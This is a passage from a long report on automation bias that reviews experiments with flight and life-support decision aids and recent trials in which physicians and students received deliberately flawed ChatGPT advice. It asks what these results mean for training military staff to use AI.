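Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, psychologists who worked with NASA, introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s. In *Automation*, her final report to the agency, Skitka described an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever one of four gauges entered its red zone, and pressed another when the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and displayed what to do.

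The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Participants knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could check the aid by looking at another part of the screen.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
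| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved participants' performance overall. Compared with the group that had no aid, they made 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly, about two fewer on the events it missed, and about four fewer on the events where it gave wrong instructions. (The group without an aid apparently responded correctly to all six events with wrong instructions, since nothing prompted them into an error.) But a participant who did whatever the aid displayed and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, so having a person check the aid added less than one correct response in a hundred.

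These participants underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still missed two in five of the events it failed to announce, so asking them only about its reliability would not have revealed the problem. Their sense of responsibility was more closely related to their errors than these estimates were. Those who felt that the aid had taken over watching the gauges and map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66).

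### Warnings, partners and accountability

Skitka's next experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. One third of the crews were told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another third that they must check every instruction. The rest got the same order, plus a briefing on people's tendency to over-rely on such aids, the omission and commission errors that result, and how to avoid such errors. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared beside every instruction.

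The order to verify had no detectable effect, nor did the word on the screen or the second crew member. Only the briefing helped. Crews who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for crews who were only ordered to check and 3.84 for crews who were only told that they could. The briefing did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all crews. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same difference between the two kinds of error in their published account of the crew experiment.

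The split probably arose because a wrong instruction gives people something to check. When the aid fails to announce an event, participants have to keep scanning the gauges unprompted while steering with the joystick. A briefing can more easily remind people to double-check a message than keep them scanning when there is no message.

Even the briefed crews followed 43% of the wrong instructions, minutes after learning about that mistake. Skitka reported only the two kinds of error for this experiment, so the results do not show whether briefed crews also rejected more good instructions. Suspicion would have done little harm in this task, because crews could confirm a good instruction by glancing at an accurate gauge, which a targeting staff often does not have.

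The failure of the second crew member matters for any army that relies on two people to approve a strike. The co-pilots in this experiment had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which simulated their other duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Skitka also pointed to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In an earlier experiment she cited, people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

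In a parallel NASA simulator study, two-person crews of professional pilots also made these errors, although the study had no solo pilots for comparison. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots used to cockpits with computer displays, and making some of them more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may lead pilots to check, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to report feeling accountable and to check. A course that could instil a sense of responsibility might still work.

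The same pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. If an instructor asks a staff after an exercise whether they checked a recommendation, they may sincerely give a wrong answer, so the computer's logs are a better source.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology put the failures into the training itself. Their participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits. When a valve or other part failed, an aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for repairing it. Participants also had two small jobs that competed for their attention, one of which was to write down a reading every minute.

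The instrument readings stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, and then appeared for only ten seconds. A log of the clicks therefore recorded what each person had checked. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, wrote that participants could verify most diagnoses from two to four readings. The group turned this into a score:

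verification score = relevant readings opened ÷ relevant readings needed

A trainee who opens two of the four readings needed to confirm a leaking valve scores 0.5, and one who accepts the diagnosis without opening any scores 0. This measure is useful because it reveals complacency even when the aid is right.

In the group's first training experiment, with 24 participants, some trainees saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during practice, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the instruments more often when there was no alarm. About one participant in five still accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is about five errors, too few to say much about whether the training prevented any.

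Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses a fault. They recruited 24 engineering students, of whom they could use 23, and taught them all to find and repair faults by hand before introducing the aid. They also told them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults they met while practicing with it. These students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how they had done. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout practice.

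The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid was right about the first nine, missed the tenth, was right about the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Met missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission error at the first missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Omission error at the second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |

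The difference at the first missed alarm is very large, but the groups were small, and the percentages correspond to about two people in eleven and eight in ten. By the second missed alarm, the students who had only been warned had caught up, because one real miss during the test had taught them what the others learned in practice. This kind of training mainly moves the first failure from the job to the classroom, rather than teaching a skill people would never otherwise acquire. That is very valuable if the first failure on the job would be an undetected missile.

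The training did not reduce commission errors. At the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the two groups, and both groups had opened only about 60% of the relevant readings when checking earlier diagnoses. Students had apparently learned to distrust the alarm but not the diagnosis, even though both came from the same aid. Bahner and colleagues regard this precision as desirable, because a person who distrusts only the faulty function is better calibrated than one who distrusts the whole machine. But the instructor then has to stage a failure of every function that matters. A modern language model that summarises reports, cites regulations and drafts plans could have very many such functions, and it can fail at each in many ways.

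Two features of the design probably made the training look more effective than it was. First, an aid that misses one fault in five is easy to learn from, and real alarms are usually far more reliable. Second, the comparison group practiced with an aid that never failed, which may have made those trainees more confident in it than plain instruction would have. The experimenter's feedback may also have mattered, because people who overlook a silent failure can't learn from it unless someone points it out.

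### First and second failures

A larger experiment gave a more encouraging result for commission errors. Manzey and colleagues tested 88 engineering students with an aid that could diagnose a fault and, once the student confirmed the diagnosis, carry out the whole repair. *Misuse of automation* (2010), a shorter account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, adds that the students first had to pass a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand, and that they were all warned to cross-check every diagnosis.

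Half the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the working session. After that, the aid was right five times in a row for some students and 20 times for others, before it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure accepted this final diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

| Students accepting the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
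|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The result is based on 11 errors. If the early failure had made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 20, so the evidence is moderate. The researchers expected a long run of correct advice to make people careless. They found no evidence that it did, but a run of 20 in two hours is short compared with months on a real job.

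After the early failure, the students' trust ratings dropped sharply, then recovered slowly over the next 15 to 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure, and took no more time to do so. A school that measured only trust might have wrongly concluded that the training was losing its effect.

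The early failure also changed how trainees behaved without making them generally suspicious, as far as the logs show. Checking one more reading usually confirms a good diagnosis. Officers can be taught to check an AI's advice without being taught to doubt the AI, but this depends on having a trustworthy source to check, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado largely lacked.

Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what those readings had shown, four of the five could not answer correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. Only one student had understood the contrary evidence and overruled it, and he could not clearly explain why.

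Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". It was more common in an earlier experiment they ran with 56 students. Eighteen accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the readings needed to check it. Students who caught the mistake spent noticeably longer on the readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual, as if they were checking without paying attention.

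This is a problem for verification drills, because a trainee can complete every step, and a log can confirm it, without the trainee taking anything in. Instructors can reduce the risk by having trainees record the value they read and, better still, what they would expect to see if the aid were wrong. I base this suggestion on the pattern of errors; the Berlin group did not test it.

All these students had learned to diagnose faults by hand, yet some still accepted a diagnosis they had the knowledge and evidence to reject. This is also relevant to the argument about whether officers should learn staff work before they use AI.

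### When people neglect a good aid

Failures in training could also make people rely too little on an aid, and the research closest to soldiers' work gives some reason to worry about this. In the early 2000s, Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues ran experiments on combat identification, which means telling friend from enemy before firing. University students looked at photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and used an automated aid to help them decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present.

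In experiments that Dzindolet and her colleagues published in 2002, nearly 275 students tended to rely on themselves. In questionnaires they favoured automated aids over human ones, but in practice they were more likely to neglect the automated aid. The researchers suggested that people expect machines to be perfect and so judge them more harshly when they err. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), they found that students who had seen the aid make mistakes came to distrust even a reliable one, unless they were told why it might err. The explanation restored trust, but it also increased reliance when the trust was unwarranted.

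So the students who saw errors in this task ended up with the problem that the Berlin students seem to have avoided. One plausible reason is that students who doubted the aid's advice about a photograph could only look at it again and guess, whereas the Berlin students had gauges they could check. If that is right, instructors should be most careful about staging failures in tasks where students cannot verify the advice, because the lesson can only make those students more or less willing to accept it. However, the two lines of research differed in many other ways, and neither was designed to test this explanation.

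Evidence from simulated command posts points to over-reliance instead. Manzey and colleagues summarise a 2007 experiment on command-and-control decisions in which accurate aids improved people's choices, while inaccurate aids led to worse choices than no aid at all. The harm was greatest when the aid recommended a single best decision. A study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft had similar results, even though the pilots could feel that the aircraft's behaviour contradicted the aid.

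### Can training prevent over-reliance?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the best-known review of this literature, concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also concluded that complacency appears mostly when people are doing several tasks at once, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

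The experiments give a more mixed picture.

| Remedy | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Order to verify, on-screen prompt or second crew member | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Briefing on the two kinds of error | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of 6 | No detectable effect |
| Missed alarms during training | No effect | Fell from 80% to 18% at the first missed alarm |
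| One wrong diagnosis early in the session | Fell from 20.4% to 4.5% | Not tested |

The review's conclusion holds if "prevented" means eliminated, since every remedy left some people following bad advice, but it is too strong if it means that training does not help. Manzey co-wrote both the review and the 2012 paper, which describes direct experience of failures as a possible "effective countermeasure". Instruction alone seems to have a weak effect, and experience of failure a stronger but narrow one. More recent work, such as the West Point comparison, has not changed that.

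The Berlin results are also less secure than they appear. The participants were students, the instruments clearly contradicted the aid when it failed, the longest test took about two hours, and no lives were at stake in the simulated spacecraft. None of the training experiments reported how often each group rejected correct advice, so they cannot provide both follow rates, for correct and incorrect advice, that are needed to measure calibrated reliance. For the armed forces, the most useful finding may be that a warning in a briefing, which is roughly what a short online course can offer, was the remedy that failed most often.

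### What airlines adopted

In 1997 Warren VanderBurgh, an instructor at American Airlines, gave pilots a lecture that became famous in the industry. He called crews who were too attached to their automation "children of the magenta", after the colour of the line that the flight computer draws for them to follow. He advised pilots to drop to a simpler level of automation, or fly by hand, when the computer was adding to their work. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble.

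It is hard to tell whether this changed how pilots respond when the computer is wrong. In January 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing how well pilots monitor automation or fly by hand. The agency was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Accident rates are little help because they depend on the aircraft, the weather and air traffic control as well as on training.

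Flying by hand also addresses only part of the problem. In the Berlin experiment with 56 students, those whose aid carried out repairs for them kept their ability to diagnose faults but, unlike the others, did not get better at stabilising the system manually. Manual practice may therefore protect the skills people need once they have noticed that the automation is wrong, but it does not obviously help them notice. Tracking where pilots look would not show whether they had noticed, either. In one simulator study with eye-tracking, pilots looked at the indicator that showed which mode the flight computer was in and still acted as though it were in another.

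## Physicians tested with flawed ChatGPT advice after a 20-hour course

The aids in the simulated cockpits and control rooms gave short alarms and instructions, mostly to students. A group led from Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan has since run three trials that come closer to a staff officer's situation. The participants were qualified physicians who had taken a course on AI, and they received advice from ChatGPT, which can give fluent arguments for a wrong answer. Physicians scored about 14 percentage points lower when the researchers planted errors in half of the advice. The trials cannot show how much the course helped, because every physician had taken one.

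### The course and the test

The 20-hour course was about 27 times as long as the Marine Corps lesson and less than half as long as the staff college elective. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group's paper on the planted errors, the course covered what language models can do, how to word requests to them (prompt engineering) and how to evaluate their output critically. LUMS has said it also taught physicians to recognise when the AI is wrong.

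The trial's public registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, required at least ten hours of training with hands-on practice. It does not mention exercises in which trainees looked for planted errors and then learned which ones they had missed, which had helped the Berlin students notice missed alarms.

All three trials used short written cases. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, named the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a second registration of the planted-error trial, sets out the marking scheme. A plausible diagnosis earned one point, while findings and next steps earned one point if partly correct and two if completely correct, so a physician who named the wrong disease could still earn a moderate score. Reviewers who did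 not know each physician's group marked the answers and converted the points to a percentage.

| | Access trial | Planted-error trial | Traffic-light trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 60, of whom 58 finished | 44 | 72 |
| AI training | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| What the researchers assigned at random | ChatGPT or no language model | Sound advice, or errors in three of six cases | A signal beside each recommendation, or none |
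| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | ChatGPT-5.1 |
| Difference in score, in percentage points | +27.5 with ChatGPT | −14.0 with errors | +7.6 with the signal |
| 95% confidence interval | 22.8 to 32.2 | −19.7 to −8.3 | 1.4 to 13.9 |

### What trained physicians gained from ChatGPT

The access trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, tested whether ChatGPT helps physicians who know how to use it. Half the physicians could use it along with their usual resources. The other half could use the medical database PubMed, Google without its AI summaries, or any other resource except a language model, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Everyone had 75 minutes for up to six cases.

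*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reported that physicians with ChatGPT averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. Both groups took about ten minutes per case, so the model raised scores without saving a detectable amount of time.

ChatGPT working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. This looks like under-reliance, because those physicians would have done better on average by copying the model's answers. But physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, the computer scientist who led the study, told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. The ideal user would have overruled the model in those cases and copied it in the rest.

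The marking scheme probably favoured ChatGPT somewhat, because a language model easily produces three diagnoses with findings for and against each, whereas a physician may leave out points that seem obvious. Some of the model's advantage may therefore reflect more complete written answers rather than better judgement. A staff college that graded AI-assisted plans against a checklist would have the same problem.

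### What happened when the advice was wrong

The planted-error trial ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly divided 44 trained physicians into two equal groups and gave both the same six cases, again with 75 minutes to finish. One group could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and detectable by trained doctors. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and physicians could also use their ordinary references.

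Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). It was larger, at 18.3 points, for the leading diagnosis alone. The researchers had planned for 25 physicians in each group so that they could detect an eight-point difference. They ended up with 22 in each, but the gap was large enough that chance is a very unlikely explanation.

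About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, with most physicians in both groups doing so, according to NEJM Clinician.

The loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice the headline figure. Both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, so if they did equally well on those, the gap on the three flawed cases would be about 28 points. Physicians who never opened the recommendations could not be misled by them. If about 70% looked at every flawed recommendation and the rest looked at none, the loss among those who looked would be roughly 40 points. Both figures are rough, and the groups could easily have differed on the cases with sound advice. A physician who spotted an error in one case might have stopped trusting ChatGPT in the next, where it was right, and some of the loss would then be under-reliance.

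The 14-point gap also combines two effects. On a flawed case, the physician lost the help of a correct recommendation and faced a persuasive wrong one. The talk abstract *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) describes the gap as a loss relative to "unassisted physicians", but the trial had no unassisted group, and the comparison group had ChatGPT's sound advice.

Wrong advice may therefore have been no worse than none. If the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points, physicians scored about 57% on them, above the 42.6% average for physicians without ChatGPT in the access trial. The two trials had different participants and may have used cases of different difficulty, so the comparison proves little. The flawed-advice trial would have needed a third group, working on the same cases without AI, to show whether the errors left physicians worse off than having no advice.

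The course did not fully protect physicians from flawed AI advice. They did much worse when some of the advice was wrong, even though they had spent hours learning to evaluate AI output, were free to ignore the advice, and had references to check it against.

### How much did the course help?

These trials cannot show whether the course reduced the damage from flawed advice. If physicians without the course would have lost 30 points to the same planted errors, the course roughly halved the damage. If they would also have lost 14, it made no difference. If they would have lost only five, perhaps because they trusted ChatGPT less, the course did harm.

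The access trial has the same limit, but its results have often been described without accounting for it. Both groups had the same training and differed only in access to ChatGPT, so the 27.5-point gain measures what ChatGPT added for trained physicians. Qazi's abstract nevertheless attributes the gain to "a structured AI literacy intervention," and the trial's own paper concludes that its results underscore the need for AI education.

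An American trial offers some indirect support for training. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians GPT-4 without a comparable course. These physicians had a median score of 76%, hardly better than the median of 74% for those using conventional resources. But American physicians without AI scored much higher than those in Pakistan (74% compared with 42.6%), so the Americans had much less room to improve. The trials also used different models. The comparison therefore can't show that training made AI more useful, but it is a good reason to test the course.

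No medical trial appears to have randomly assigned physicians to AI training and then observed how they responded to correct and incorrect advice. Studies of other courses mostly compare participants' results before and after training. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, a multinational study of general practitioners and internists, found higher scores on simulated cases after a tailored course. Participants volunteered, and the analysis included only those who finished both tests, so the sample probably leaned towards people already keen on AI. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, 139 students rated their own AI literacy at 3.57 on average before the teaching and 4.23 after it, but these ratings reflect stated attitudes rather than behaviour.

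A hospital could fill the gap with the same staggered start that would suit the staff college elective. Half the group would take the course first, and the hospital would test everyone before the other half started. Some test cases should come without AI advice.

### Medical students with a lecture and a chatbot

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tried much shorter training on second-year medical students in the United States. The students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a built-in chatbot and ranked them again.

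Of 185 students, 65 ranked the diagnoses more accurately after using the chatbot, 26 ranked them less accurately, and 94 were equally accurate before and after. The students who started out weakest gained the most.

Students whose answers got worse and students whose answers improved both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the chatbot influenced them, but not whether it made their answers better. Hayden and colleagues consider this consistent with automation bias. If an instructor asked a class "Did the AI influence you?", the answers would be fairly honest but wouldn't help identify the students it had misled.

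Every student heard the lecture, so the study cannot show whether it had any effect. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the case a second time. Students who do unusually badly on a first attempt also tend to do better on the next, which would make the weakest students appear to have benefited most. Hayden and colleagues recommend a faculty-led discussion after the exercise, which could help if faculty showed each student which change had been a mistake.

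In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues found that misleading AI explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it. The students' confidence did not reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones, so a rule such as "check the AI whenever you feel unsure" would have missed many of their errors.

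### A traffic light beside the advice

The Lahore group's next trial kept the training the same and changed how the recommendations were displayed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a test of 72 AI-trained physicians, who again had six cases with optional recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received errors in three of the six cases. One group's recommendation panel also showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a confidence percentage and coloured light beside each recommendation.

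ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* explains how the researchers planned to compute the light. Three language models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the program averaged the three ratings:

s = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) ÷ 3

The light was red if the average rating, s, was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests, orange if s was above that accuracy but below 100%, and green only if s was 100%. Suppose the usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 95, 90 and 40 average 75, so the light is red. Ratings of 100, 100 and 45 average about 82, so the light is orange, and the user can't tell that one model gave a much lower rating than the others. In Joyce's grading exercise at the staff college, people were told to look for this kind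 of disagreement. Showing all three ratings would reveal it, but would give a busy user more to read.

Physicians who saw the reminder and the light scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to about as large as the loss in the planted-error trial. The score also averages results for sound and flawed advice, so it does not show whether the light helped physicians reject errors, accept good recommendations or both.

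The light is part of the system's design. It worked while it was on the screen, but the trial did not test whether physicians judged advice any better after it was removed. An officer who had learned to wait for a red light would be no better off using a program without one, and might be worse off. The accuracy reminder is closer to training, since an instructor could give the same figure in a lecture, but the trial always combined it with the light, so the results do not show the separate effect of either.

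Evidence from Turkey suggests that a general reminder has little effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases and then showed them advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that always disagreed with their answer. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with an on-screen warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and 15.3% of the time without one. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but it is consistent with the simulated flights in which the word "Verify" beside every instruction also had no detectable effect. Unlike the coloured light, which differs from case to case, a constant warning cannot help anyone decide which recommendation to doubt.

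The light may work less well on a model's own mistakes than on planted ones. When researchers alter ChatGPT's answer, the three models that rate it, including ChatGPT's own latest version, would probably not have written the altered text, so they have a good chance of giving it a low rating. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, the other models may well make the same mistake and report high confidence in the answer, which would turn the light orange or green. Before relying on the light, a hospital or a headquarters would need to know how often it turns red for mistakes that nobody planted.

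### What carries over to a military staff

A physician reviewing AI advice on a written case and a staff officer reviewing an AI-drafted assessment both compare a fluent recommendation with the evidence and take responsibility for the result. But the differences in expertise, time, feedback and opposition mostly suggest that officers would find this harder.

Experience usually helps people resist wrong advice, to varying degrees. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An AI product that performs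 flawlessly in a demonstration to a headquarters may likewise lead staff to accept its later mistakes.

In other studies, wrong AI advice affected experts less than students. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced physicians kept their accuracy when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. Clinicians see patients every day, but many officers do a given staff job for two or three years and seldom do it in war, so they may be closer to the students than their rank suggests.

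The Lahore trials also tested only wrong advice, not cases where the AI failed to flag something. Such omissions may be worse. Radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when an AI failed to mark a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also spent less time looking at those images. An analyst searching drone imagery for launchers has much the same task.

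The physicians had more time than many military users will. They had 75 minutes for six cases, about 12 minutes each, in a quiet session with reference works available. That may be comparable to the time for reviewing a paragraph of a plan, but the hypothetical analyst with 300 recommended targets in a ten-hour shift had two minutes for each. The trials did not vary the time limit, so it is only a reasonable guess that the loss would have been larger with less time.

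A physician who misdiagnoses a patient may find out from a blood test or when the patient returns a week later, but staff officers in a headquarters seldom learn of their mistakes, especially if the enemy controls the ground. Training can make up for some of this missing feedback. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in treating sepsis, proposes that clinicians form their own view before seeing the AI's and practise in simulations with deliberately wrong recommendations, but did not test either idea. Some military exercises already plant errors in a similar way.

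Enemies try to deceive military staffs, a problem physicians don't face with disease. The nearest medical evidence comes from a study in which researchers manipulated some of the cases that radiologists read with AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reported that, with standard AI, the manipulation led the least experienced readers into automation bias in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Showing readers what the AI had based its answer on cut the figure for the least experienced to 20.0%, but the most experienced were still misled in about one manipulated case in six.

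An enemy could also tailor its deception to defeat the safeguard. If a staff used three language models to rate each recommendation, and all three relied on the same imagery, a good decoy would fool them all and the signal could turn green. ChatGPT had no access to the physicians' reference books, and nobody had tampered with them. For an officer, the equivalent is a source that the AI did not use and the enemy did not supply, such as a patrol's report. An army repeating the Lahore test on its own staff could have a separate team write the false reports, show that team which ones the signal caught, and run the test again with better ones.

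## Short lessons and literacy tests: does knowing about AI change its use?

The Lahore trials could not show what effect their course had, because every physician had taken it. Outside medicine, a few researchers have given a lesson about AI to some people and not to others, then compared how the two groups used the AI. These lessons often change what people know about AI or how much they say they trust it, but they rarely help people reject wrong advice without also rejecting more good advice. The best recent example of a lesson that did so comes from a French middle school.

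### Four minutes of reading about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school to read either a lesson on ChatGPT or, as a control, a general introduction. The lesson explained how ChatGPT predicts text, showed real examples of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. Students spent about four minutes on the lesson and less than a minute on the introduction.

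Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with ChatGPT's answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. The wrong answers were ChatGPT's own mistakes, and the researchers chose ones that looked trustworthy at first.

| | Read the lesson | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Wrong advice followed | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Difference between follow rates | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

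The result resembles that of the invented course A, because students who read the lesson followed both right and wrong advice less often and were no better at telling them apart. Only the fall in following right advice was statistically significant. With so few students, the true change in following wrong advice could be anything from a drop of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru doubted that general aversion to ChatGPT explained the result, because aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But it may have reduced over-reliance by too little to detect with 36 students.

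The design may also have exaggerated under-reliance. Students had to decide whether to use ChatGPT's answer before giving their own, and those who declined could no longer choose that answer. A student who wanted to solve the puzzle alone therefore counted as rejecting good advice.

Rejecting bad advice did not help much either. Students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time.

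Students who read the lesson reported knowing more than the control group did about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. They did not report knowing more about its limitations, perhaps because they had already heard of them.

### Two hours of practice in a French school

A longer lesson with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop, less than three times as long as the Marine Corps course. Pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised in small groups by predicting whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt.

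Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem but did not tell the pupils that half of the prompts lacked important information and were likely to produce vague or incomplete answers.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a weak prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
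| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group accepted fewer weak prompts than the control group, did not reliably accept fewer good ones, and judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. They also seem to have learned what makes a prompt good. When pupils in the control group replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about four points lower than when they accepted it. Workshop pupils' scores did not drop when they did the same.

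This evidence has weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so one group may already have been better at science. Their analysis treated the pupils as if they had been assigned individually, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Discrimination (d′) was 0.53 for the workshop group and 0.28 for the others, a gap that chance could explain. Accepting a weak prompt is also only a step towards accepting a wrong answer.

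The effect would not have shown up in questionnaires. The workshop barely changed pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and knowledge of it, and those ratings had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01).

### A lesson that makes people harder to persuade

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had American adults act as a language model by guessing the next word, imitating sample answers and picking the reply that a scoring system would prefer. These tasks mirror the three main stages of training such a model. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked each of the 274 participants for a charitable donation, pressed them for money without stating a cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel.

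People who had done the role-play had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, although the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about two-thirds. They also rated their AI literacy higher. Their trust in AI fell by about as much as the control group's, so measuring only trust would have shown no effect of the lesson.

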